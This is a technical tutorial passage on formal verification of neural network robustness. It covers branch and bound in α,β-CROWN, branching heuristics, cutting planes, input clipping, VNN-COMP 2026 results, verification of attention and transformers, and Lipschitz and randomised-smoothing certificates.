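A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a verifier doesn't need the triangle relaxation for it once the sign of its input is fixed. When a bound does not settle the problem, branch and bound splits the problem into cases by the sign of one ReLU's input, bounds each case, and splits again any case that is still unsettled.

The mixed-integer search of Tjeng and colleagues already split the problem into cases and bounded each one, but it solved a linear program for every case. α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation instead and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Its wins in the annual competition include 2021, 2025 and 2026.

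### One round of the search

For one image, the search goes as follows:

1. Attack the network. If the attack finds a misclassified input in the perturbation region, the answer is "falsified".
2. Bound the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the answer is "verified".
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the region into the part where its input is at least zero and the part where it is negative.
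4. Bound the margin in each part.
5. Discard every part with a positive bound.
6. Take one of the remaining parts and return to step 3.

The answer is "verified" once no parts remain and "unknown" if time runs out first. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN as running in this order, so it starts splitting only on images that neither the attack nor the first bound has settled.

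### Three cases for the small network

On the two-input network with c = 2.5, the attack fails because there is no adversarial example. The triangle relaxations allow a1 + a2 to reach 3, so the first lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. The verifier can then split on the first ReLU, whose input is x1 + x2.

If that input is zero or less, a1 is zero. Since a2 is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, so the verifier discards this half of the square.

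If the input is at least zero, a1 equals x1 + x2. The second ReLU still has its triangle, which gives a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, so

a1 + a2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The bound has not changed. Recomputing the second triangle would not help, because x1 − x2 still ranges from −2 to 2 in this half. The verifier therefore also has to split on the second ReLU.

| Stage | Case | Largest a1 + a2 | Margin bound |
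|---|---|---|---|
| No split | whole square | 3 | −0.5 |
| First split | first ReLU inactive | 2 | 0.5 |
| First split | first ReLU active | 3 | −0.5 |
| Second split | both active | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second split | first active, second inactive | 2 | 0.5 |

The cases where the first ReLU is inactive, where both are active, and where only the first is active now cover the square. All three have positive bounds, so the network is safe, and the bound of 0.5 is the exact smallest margin. Checking every activation pattern would have taken four cases, but the verifier did not need to split the second ReLU when the first was inactive.

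### The β multipliers

Fixing the two ReLUs was enough here, and CROWN can do that on its own by replacing each triangle with a line. But a split also restricts the inputs in a branch, and CROWN does not use this restriction. Suppose the margin of some network is 2.5 − 2·x1 − x2 in the branch with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets −0.5 at (1, 1), which is outside the branch. The smallest margin within the branch is 1.5, at (1, −1).

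A linear-programming solver can take x1 + x2 ≤ 0 as one more constraint, but such solvers are slow and hard to run on GPUs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the constraint into bound propagation with a multiplier β ≥ 0, much as λ was used earlier to derive the dual bound. In the example, the expression to minimise becomes

2.5 − 2·x1 − x2 + β(x1 + x2).

The added term is never positive inside the branch, so the minimum over the square is still a valid lower bound for the branch. For a given β it equals

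2.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|.

Setting β = 0 gives CROWN's bound, −0.5. With β = 0.5 the bound is 0.5, which is enough for a proof, and any β between 1 and 2 gives the exact value, 1.5.

In a deep network, every split ReLU has its own β. As the verifier works backwards through the layers, it adds βz for each ReLU split to the negative side and subtracts βz for each one split to the positive side, then substitutes the previous layer's formula as before. Finally, it uses a few steps of gradient ascent to adjust the multipliers β together with the slopes α of the ReLUs that are still unstable. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, as it did when only the slopes were adjusted.

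Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, the bound equals that of the triangle linear program with the split constraints included, provided both use the same input ranges l and u. The limit that Salman and colleagues measured therefore still applies inside each branch, although each split removes one triangle.

The multipliers also reveal branches that contain no inputs at all. Suppose a third ReLU has input x1 − 0.5, and the search reaches the branch with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but the first two imply that x1 is at most zero, which contradicts the third. With multipliers β, β and 2β, the added terms are

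β(x1 + x2) + β(x1 − x2) + 2β(0.5 − x1) = β.

When the constraints in a branch contradict each other, the bound rises without limit as β increases, so the verifier soon finds it positive and discards the branch. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so a search based on it also needs a linear-programming solver to be complete.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems for each. Every problem concerned one image and one wrong class, and had a one-hour time limit. These are the results for the network they call Base.

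| Method | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. The linear-programming search examined fewer than one branch every two seconds, while β-CROWN examined about 2,000 a second. The figures for the first two methods come from their own developers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap in speed.

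### Choosing which ReLU to split

A poor choice near the start slows the search because every later branch inherits it. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the bound, and picks the one with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses BaBSR to shortlist candidates, then computes bounds for both halves of each split and picks the ReLU with the largest improvement. On the Base network, this cut the average number of branches by more than half.

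Davis and colleagues extended the trial to two levels of splits. In the first five rounds, their version of α,β-CROWN takes 15 candidates, simulates a split on each, and then simulates another in each half. Candidates score higher if they make progress in both halves, because an uneven split leaves one half almost as hard as the original problem. If p and q measure the progress in the two halves, the score includes the term pq/(p + q + 1), which is 0.8 for progress of 9 and 1 but 2.3 for 5 and 5.

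The extra work made the search faster but led to few additional solved problems. With a limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 112 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems with either rule, while its total on 200 TinyImageNet problems rose from 129 to 130. On problems that needed splitting, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the network. The gain was larger in Marabou, the exact verifier that Shmuel and Katz used, where lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 in one set of 235.

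Another approach starts from the input at which the bound failed. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) finds this input from the linear bound. On the small network with c = 2.5, the first bound is m ≥ 0.5 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. The bound does not depend on x2, so the paper's rule sets x2 to the lower end of its range, and the candidate is (1, −1). The procedure runs the real network on this input and gets a margin of 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

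The next step is to compare each triangle with the real ReLU at that input. The first ReLU has input 0, where the triangle allows an output of 1 but the true output is 0. The second has input 2, where the triangle is exact. The first ReLU caused the error, so it is the one to split. With c = 1.5, the same candidate has a real margin of −0.5, so it is an adversarial example and the search ends without a split.

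Rules that favour wide input ranges can lead to a different split. In an example from the same paper, two ReLUs have the same influence on the output, but one has an input range of −2 to 18 and the other −4 to 4. At the candidate input, the first ReLU's input is 8 and the second's is 0. The triangle overestimates the first ReLU's output by 1 and the second's by 2, so splitting the narrower one removes the larger error. The method weights these errors by each neuron's effect on the bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it produced smaller search trees and took less time than the established rules.

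### Cutting planes

α,β-CROWN also uses constraints that link several neurons, such as a1 + a2 ≤ 2 on the small network. Optimisation researchers call them cutting planes, because they cut impossible points out of the relaxation. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier includes two methods of this kind, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN gives each cutting plane a multiplier, so bound propagation can use it in the same way as a split constraint.

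BICCOS derives new cutting planes from the branches that the search has already proven. Suppose the verifier proves the branch in which ReLUs 5 and 9 are active and ReLU 12 is inactive. In the notation of the mixed-integer program, where d is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, no adversarial example can have d5 = 1, d9 = 1 and d12 = 0 all at once. It must therefore satisfy

d5 + d9 + (1 − d12) ≤ 2.

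The inequality holds for every adversarial example, which is enough for a search that only needs to rule them out. Other inputs may well violate it, because the proven branch can contain some. Other branches can use the inequality even if they have not split on any of the three ReLUs.

### Clipping the input region

The width of each triangle depends on the bounds l and u, which the verifier computes before the search begins. In principle, it could tighten them again in every branch. Wang and colleagues showed how to optimise them together with the final bound, using separate α and β variables for each hidden neuron's bounds. In a network with L layers of d neurons, this takes on the order of L²d² variables, so they let the neurons in a layer share variables.

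Even so, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that existing programs usually keep the initial ranges throughout the search and optimise only the last layer's bounds. Hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, and updating all their ranges takes more time than the tighter triangles save.

Their alternative is to shrink the input region, which they call clipping. On the small network with c = 2.5, the bound m ≥ 0.5 − x1 is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any adversarial example must have x1 ≥ 0.5 and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. Both ReLUs then have the same narrower ranges that Ehlers's program found, which are enough to prove the network safe without splitting. His program solved several linear programs to find these ranges, whereas clipping uses one formula per input coordinate.

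To clip one input's range with a constraint g1·x1 + … + gn·xn + h ≤ 0, the program sets all the other inputs to the values that make the left side smallest, then computes how far that input can move before the constraint fails. Split constraints can also be used for clipping, but they do not always help. For example, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 leaves the square unclipped, because x1 can still be 1 if x2 is −1, and the other limits remain reachable.

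Clipping to a box loses information, since the inputs that satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0 form a triangle, not a square. A second version, complete clipping, keeps the constraint and bounds each neuron with a multiplier. The bound is piecewise linear in β, like 2.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β| above, which changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2. The program can therefore sort these points and pick the best one without gradient ascent. When there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues timed complete clipping at 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten steps, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

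In one example, a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, updating the ranges by full bound propagation took about 10 seconds per branch, while recomputing them from stored formulas over the clipped box took 0.3 seconds. On some problems, clipping reduced the number of branches by 96%.

### What repeated splitting guarantees

With ReLUs, the search is finite because k unstable ones give at most 2^k fully split cases. A fully split case has no triangle relaxations left, so the best β gives its exact smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the case is safe, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. Smooth activation functions do not become linear after any finite number of splits, a problem the next section discusses.

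The proof assumes that the program finds the best β in every case. A few steps of gradient ascent may not reach it. If they don't, the bound is still valid, but a safe case may go unproven.

Time matters more in practice. At about 2,000 branches a second, a verifier can examine two million branches in 1,000 seconds, roughly the number in a complete search tree for 20 ReLUs. The small MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues trained on PGD examples averaged 546 unstable ReLUs per image, so the search can finish on such a network only if it proves most branches after a few splits.

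Extra time also brings diminishing returns. On each of the three CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN solved over 90% of the problems within 10 seconds. On the Base network it had solved 97% after an hour, so the rest of the hour settled less than another 7%. The average time per problem on that network was 118 seconds, of which the three unsolved problems account for 108 if each timeout counts as a full hour.

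A search that stops early has proven some branches and left others open. On the small network with c = 2.5, stopping after the first split would leave the overall bound unchanged at −0.5, because the overall bound is the lowest among the open branches. The verifier would have shown that no adversarial example has x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but it would have neither a proof nor a counterexample for the rest of the square. Such a partial result is hard to use for an image classifier, because it covers the images that give certain hidden neurons a particular sign, and it is hard to say which images those are.

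Still, a search stopped early can settle many more images than a single relaxation. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the same 1,000 images per network that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, it proved 735 images safe, compared with 528 for OptC2V. That left 176 images without a proof or a successful attack, down from 383. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it proved 727 images safe, five fewer than the upper limit set by attacks. For the fully connected networks, the program spent up to 80% of its time running a mixed-integer solver to tighten some of the ranges before splitting began.

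The gap in computation was larger in the comparison with semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite method SDP-FO took two to three GPU-hours for each pair of image and wrong class, or about 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 images. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it proved 43.4% of the images safe, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% safe in an average of 21 seconds per image. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 76.5%.

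### CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and VGG-16 in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. One of its answers was wrong, a case that the section on SoundnessBench examines. The table shows its results on four sets of image classifiers.

| Problem set | Networks | Problems | Proven safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
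| CIFAR-100 | 2, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 1, with 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 1, with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Certifiably trained networks | 6 | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

α,β-CROWN therefore settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, or 80%, and 177 of the 200 TinyImageNet problems, or 88.5%. The limit was 100 seconds per problem. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 158 and 178. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it also relies on branch and bound.

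These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, did not use a plain random sample of images. For CIFAR-100, they drew random test images for each network, then removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, to make the set harder. They kept a share of images with adversarial examples, around 18%, to catch verifiers that wrongly report proofs. They filtered the TinyImageNet images in a similar way. The success rates would probably be higher on ordinary test images, which include the easy ones. On the other hand, the team had used CROWN bounds in training the CIFAR-100 networks, which makes networks easier to verify.

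About 36 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems should have an adversarial example, and α,β-CROWN found 33. Most of its 40 undecided problems therefore probably have no known proof or counterexample.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competitor written by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea of how much splitting contributed. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved no image safe in either set. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

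VGG-16, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters, by far the most of any network in the table. Its input has 150,528 values, from 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed this set and chose the pixels to perturb at random. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases safe, Vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15 each. The six-hour limit for the set allowed an average of 20 minutes per case.

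The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard these cases were. If only one input value can change, the perturbation region is a line segment, and most ReLUs may keep the same sign along it. The verifier still has to propagate each bound through the whole network, so it must be able to handle a very large one, but it may need few splits or none. For the same ε, the proof is much harder when all 150,528 values can change. Eighteen proofs, some of them for changes to very few pixels, do not show that α,β-CROWN could certify VGG-16 on a typical test set at the radii used for smaller networks.

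### Timeouts on certifiably trained networks

The last set in the table comes from the six convolutional networks whose accuracy appears in an earlier section. Kaulen trained them with a method that combines a loss on adversarial examples with a loss on interval bounds. When he checked them using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out.

| Network | ε | Timeouts among 10,000 images | Share |
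|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 2/255 | 658 | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, wide | 2/255 | 1,433 | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 8/255 | 134 | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, wide | 8/255 | 132 | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, seven layers | 1/255 | 236 | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, seven layers, wide | 1/255 | 401 | 4.01% |

Only 5% of cases overall were unsettled, but they took nearly three million seconds, or about 35 days if the program had run them one after another. Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training.

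Timeouts can change which network appears more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wide one. If every timed-out image were safe, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, reversing the order. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the certified accuracies whether the wide network is less robust or only harder to verify.

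For the competition, Kaulen selected ten problems per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in his own runs: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Of the resulting 60 problems, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 and timed out on 18. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes per problem, about a third of the limit in his runs. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 problems, proving 27 safe and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck also found 11 counterexamples but proved only 22 problems safe. The next two tools, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, settled 20 and 16 problems.

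## Vision transformers, and certificates that use no convex relaxation

The classifiers in earlier sections consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLUs, whereas a vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and updates each patch using information from the others, a step called attention. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the image, and these products stay curved however finely a verifier splits the problem.

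For each patch, the network computes three lists of numbers as weighted sums: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it multiplies that patch's query, entry by entry, with the key of patch j and adds up the products. The result, usually divided by a constant, is the score s_j. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

p_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The attention weights p_1, …, p_n are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values, p_1·v_1 + … + p_n·v_n. A ReLU layer multiplies each varying quantity by a fixed weight, but in attention a changed pixel can alter the queries, keys and values together, so both the scores and the average contain products of two varying factors.

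### Four bounds on a product

Suppose x lies between l1 and u1, and y between l2 and u2. Neither x − l1 nor y − l2 can be negative, so (x − l1)(y − l2) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the first of four bounds, and the other pairs of limits give the rest:

xy ≥ l2·x + l1·y − l1·l2
xy ≥ u2·x + u1·y − u1·u2
xy ≤ u2·x + l1·y − l1·u2
xy ≤ l2·x + u1·y − u1·l2

Together they describe the smallest convex set that contains the product's graph over the box. If x and y both run from −1 to 1, they allow any value from −1 to 1 at the point (0, 0), where the true product is 0. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two intervals, here 2 × 2 / 4 = 1.

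Bound propagation can use only one lower and one upper bound at a time. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) therefore mixes two lower bounds in proportions α and 1 − α, and two upper bounds in the same way. Any such mixture is a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient ascent, as it does with the slopes of ReLU bounds.

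The four bounds also don't reflect any link between the factors. If y always equals x, the product is x² and never negative, but the lower bounds over the same box still allow −1. Splitting at zero fixes this case. On the half where both factors lie between 0 and 1, the first bound becomes xy ≥ 0. Errors can also add up, because the score for a query with 64 entries is a sum of 64 products.

### Bounding softmax

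Softmax is harder to bound because it divides one varying quantity by another. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these ranges as if the exponential and the sum were independent gives 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

It helps to divide the top and bottom by e^(s_j), so that only differences between scores remain:

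p_j = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(s_k − s_j) over all k other than j).

A verifier can bound this in three steps:

1. A tangent bounds each exponential from below and the line joining its endpoints bounds it from above, as for the upward-curving part of a sigmoid.
2. The sum D of these exponentials and 1 is linear in them, so adding the lines gives linear bounds on D.
3. The function 1/D also curves upwards for positive D, so a tangent and a joining line bound it in turn.

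For the two scores above, this limits the first weight to between 0.21 and 0.79 when the scores are equal, while the true value is 0.5. Much of the error comes from treating the exponential and the division separately. With only two scores, the weight is exactly the sigmoid of s_1 − s_2, and CROWN's two lines around the sigmoid on that range are 0.055 apart.

Bounding each weight separately also loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1. If v_1 and v_2 both equal 1, the output must be 1, but bounding each weight by 0.88 gives an upper bound of 1.76. With CROWN's linear bounds on the sigmoid, the slopes for the two weights cancel and the upper bound is 1.055.

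Wei and colleagues published convex bounds for the whole softmax function in 2023. Shi and colleagues compared them with α,β-CROWN on three small attention networks for MNIST, using 500 images at ε = 0.02. On the largest network, Wei and colleagues' method verified 206 images, compared with 176 for α,β-CROWN without splitting. With splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 232, less than half of the 482 images on which attacks failed.

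### Splitting a curve

Shi and colleagues' splitting method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. It can split the range of any neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, at any point in that range, rather than only splitting ReLUs at zero. If the neuron feeds several functions, such as a product and a tanh, one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

The middle of the range is often a poor place to split. For example, e^t for t between −2 and 2 can be enclosed by the line joining its endpoints and the tangent at the middle of the range, with an area of 11.0 between the two lines. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 3.4. Splitting at 0.6 reduces it further, to 2.6, because the curve bends most on the right.

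GenBaB chooses the split point that minimises this area. It computes the best points in advance for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table. Computing the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the margin bound after each possible split, using linear formulas saved from the first bound computation. On one network with sine activations, a simpler rule for choosing neurons, with each range split in the middle, verified 9 of 100 images. GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and its precomputed split points raised it to 60.

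Shi and colleagues also tested four transformers with ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, with a 300-second limit per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images on which a PGD attack succeeded.

| Transformer | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting any nonlinear function | Images left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
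| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Across the four networks, splitting raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so also splitting the curved parts of attention added just seven. Most of the progress on these transformers therefore came from a technique that already existed for ReLU networks. The bounds on attention may still be loose, since 58 images remained undecided.

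GenBaB helps more on networks without ReLUs. On a network with sine activations and four layers of 500 neurons, it raised the number of verified images from 4 to 22 out of 100. On two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in steps, it raised the number from 16 to 20 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other.

### When the search can stop

Unlike a ReLU, which splits at zero into two linear pieces, a smooth nonlinear function is still curved after a split. Halving the function's input range cuts the relaxation error to about a quarter, so repeated splitting shrinks the error quickly without reaching zero.

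For example, suppose a network computes x² in two separate places and its margin is

δ + x² − x²,

with x between −1 and 1. The margin is always δ, but a verifier that bounds the two squares separately cannot cancel them. On a piece of width w, the upper line for x² lies w²/4 above the best lower line, so the margin bound is δ − w²/4. This is positive only if w is less than 2√δ. With δ = 0.01, repeated halving needs 16 pieces. With δ = 0.0001 it needs 128, and with δ = 0 it never finishes.

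The search can end once the total error is smaller than the smallest margin's distance from zero. If the network is safe, the smallest margin is positive, because the margin changes continuously and the perturbation region includes its boundary. A search that keeps narrowing every relevant range will therefore eventually finish, but nobody knows in advance how many splits it needs. If ten neurons each require 16 pieces, there can be 16^10 combinations, or about a trillion. If the smallest margin is negative, small enough pieces will lead to an adversarial example. The search can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

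A search over curved functions has no limit like the 2^k limit on a ReLU search, so a safe network with a very small margin can take far longer to verify than a similar one with a larger margin.

### Transformers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 included two transformers for CIFAR-10, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. The team made them small because transformers are hard to verify.

| | First transformer | Second transformer |
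|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Each has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the current input, which adds another division where both the numerator and the denominator vary. After training, batch normalisation only scales and shifts by fixed constants, so it is linear.

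The set had 100 images per network at ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds allowed per image. It excluded images that a method like plain CROWN could verify, and images on which PGD found an adversarial example using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 images safe. ACT, a tool by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui of the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200.

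ACT's proofs may all be correct. The attack had failed on every image, and ACT's developers say it checks its bounds against sampled runs of a network to detect errors. But a program that answered "verified" every time would have received the same score, unless a rival found an adversarial example that the attack had missed. According to the benchmark's description in Ladner and colleagues, the set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason.

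ACT's other results are mixed. It came tenth overall. It settled 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, which use networks with millions of parameters, while α,β-CROWN settled 160. It also received ten penalties, three on ACAS Xu and seven on digit classifiers with simulated distortions. Other tools had found counterexamples to all seven of the digit problems, but the results don't show whether ACT claimed false proofs there or submitted counterexamples that failed the check. Without an independent check, its 200 transformer proofs are weak evidence that transformers of this size are now easy to verify.

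Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the input region has few dimensions. Another set of problems in the competition used image generators, some containing vision transformers, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Each network has only five inputs: a distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. It generates an image and estimates the distance from it, and the estimate must be close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

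### Language models

Language models also use attention, but they are much larger. The smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as the competition's image transformers. In the title of a 2026 paper, Duong, Le and Nguyen present ZonoGPT as a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition.

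An abstract domain is a family of sets that a verifier uses to enclose the possible values in a network. The name ZonoGPT suggests zonotopes, which several verifiers already use. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, if x = 1 + 0.1e and y = 1 − 0.1e, their product is 1 − 0.01e², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track the shared unknown e, so it gives the wider range 0.81 to 1.21. Most products also leave terms such as e1·e2, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the verifier replaces them with a new unknown and loses some precision.

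The competition's own language benchmark, safeNLP, covers two small classifiers and leaves the language model unverified. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns sentences into lists of numbers. Each classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 ReLUs. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries.

For each sentence, the benchmark's creators generated variants by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing with the language model Vicuna. They took the smallest box containing the numbers for all the variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 safe and finding counterexamples for 662.

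A proof of this kind covers every variant whose numbers fall inside the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that possibly no sentence produces. The proofs cover only the filter that recognises when someone asks a chatbot if it is a robot, not whether the chatbot answers truthfully.

### Bounding how fast the scores can change

Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing have both certified ImageNet classifiers without convex relaxation, so a network's size alone does not make relaxation necessary. Both methods usually need a classifier built or modified for the purpose. Proving that an existing ReLU network is robust when each pixel's change is limited separately still generally requires a relaxation or an exact search.

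A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a network's output can change. It can justify the step sizes in a search like DLV's, and it can also certify an image directly. If the margin at an image is m and can change by at most K per unit of distance, every input closer than m/K has a positive margin. Given K, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch distances is a simple way to get K. In the two-input network, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which stretches distances by √2. ReLUs never increase distances, and adding the two outputs can stretch them by another √2, so K = 2. With c = 1.5, the margin at (0, 0) is 1.5, which certifies a distance of 0.75. Adversarial examples begin at exactly that distance, at (0.75, 0).

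The same calculation can also be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2. Together they leave the input unchanged, but multiplying their largest stretches gives 4 instead of 1. These errors multiply over many layers, so the bound is usually useless on an ordinary network.

Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed amount, for example by keeping the weight matrices close to rotations. Chiu and colleagues note that tight verification for Euclidean distance had so far been possible only on networks trained to keep this amount small. On such networks, even multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors gives useful bounds.

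The restriction lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues extended this approach to ImageNet in 2023 and certified about 35% of test images against changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or about 0.14. Attention is harder to restrict because it multiplies terms that depend on the input, and the slope of a product grows with its factors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so designers have to modify it or limit its inputs.

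### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it only needs to run the network. It makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common class.

Suppose the correct class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An adversary who moves the image changes which copies are likely, but can only do so gradually. The worst case is a flat boundary with every misclassified input on its far side. If a share p of the copies falls on the near side, the boundary is at a distance of

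R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The correct class keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary. Any other arrangement of misclassified inputs with the same p loses votes no faster, so no change shorter than R can alter the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. This gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest possible with that many samples at that confidence. The certificate can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% for each image.

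Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this method in 2019 to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius in 2022. They removed most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, then classified the results with an existing transformer of about 300 million parameters. The transformer was some 4,000 times larger than those in the competition. Its attention layers caused no special difficulty because the method uses only the network's outputs.

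The guarantee applies to the vote, so the original network may still have adversarial examples close to the image. Each prediction takes many runs of the network, and certifying an image takes thousands more. Noise removes detail, so a larger σ allows larger certified radii but usually lowers accuracy.

The certified region is also a ball, which is a poor match for a limit on each pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by ε gives a total change of length 388ε, so a radius of 0.5 covers such a change only when ε is at most 0.0013, about a third of one step in an 8-bit image. The ball does include changing a single value by half its range, which a small limit on each pixel excludes. The 71% is therefore not comparable with the certified accuracies for pixel limits in earlier sections.

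Some competition tools also use sampling, but with a weaker guarantee. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction for networks that are too large for its other methods. Conformal prediction samples inputs, records the outputs, and derives a range that will contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that the new input comes from the same distribution as the samples, but an adversary can deliberately choose an input that random sampling would almost never produce.

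## What an exact adversarial example provides, and what remains without one

When an exact verifier finds a network unsafe, it returns an input that the network misclassifies, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the verifier also proves that the network misclassifies no closer input, researchers know the true distance to the nearest adversarial example and can use it to evaluate attacks and defences. A relaxation that fails to prove safety provides neither the input nor the distance.

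### Finding the nearest adversarial example

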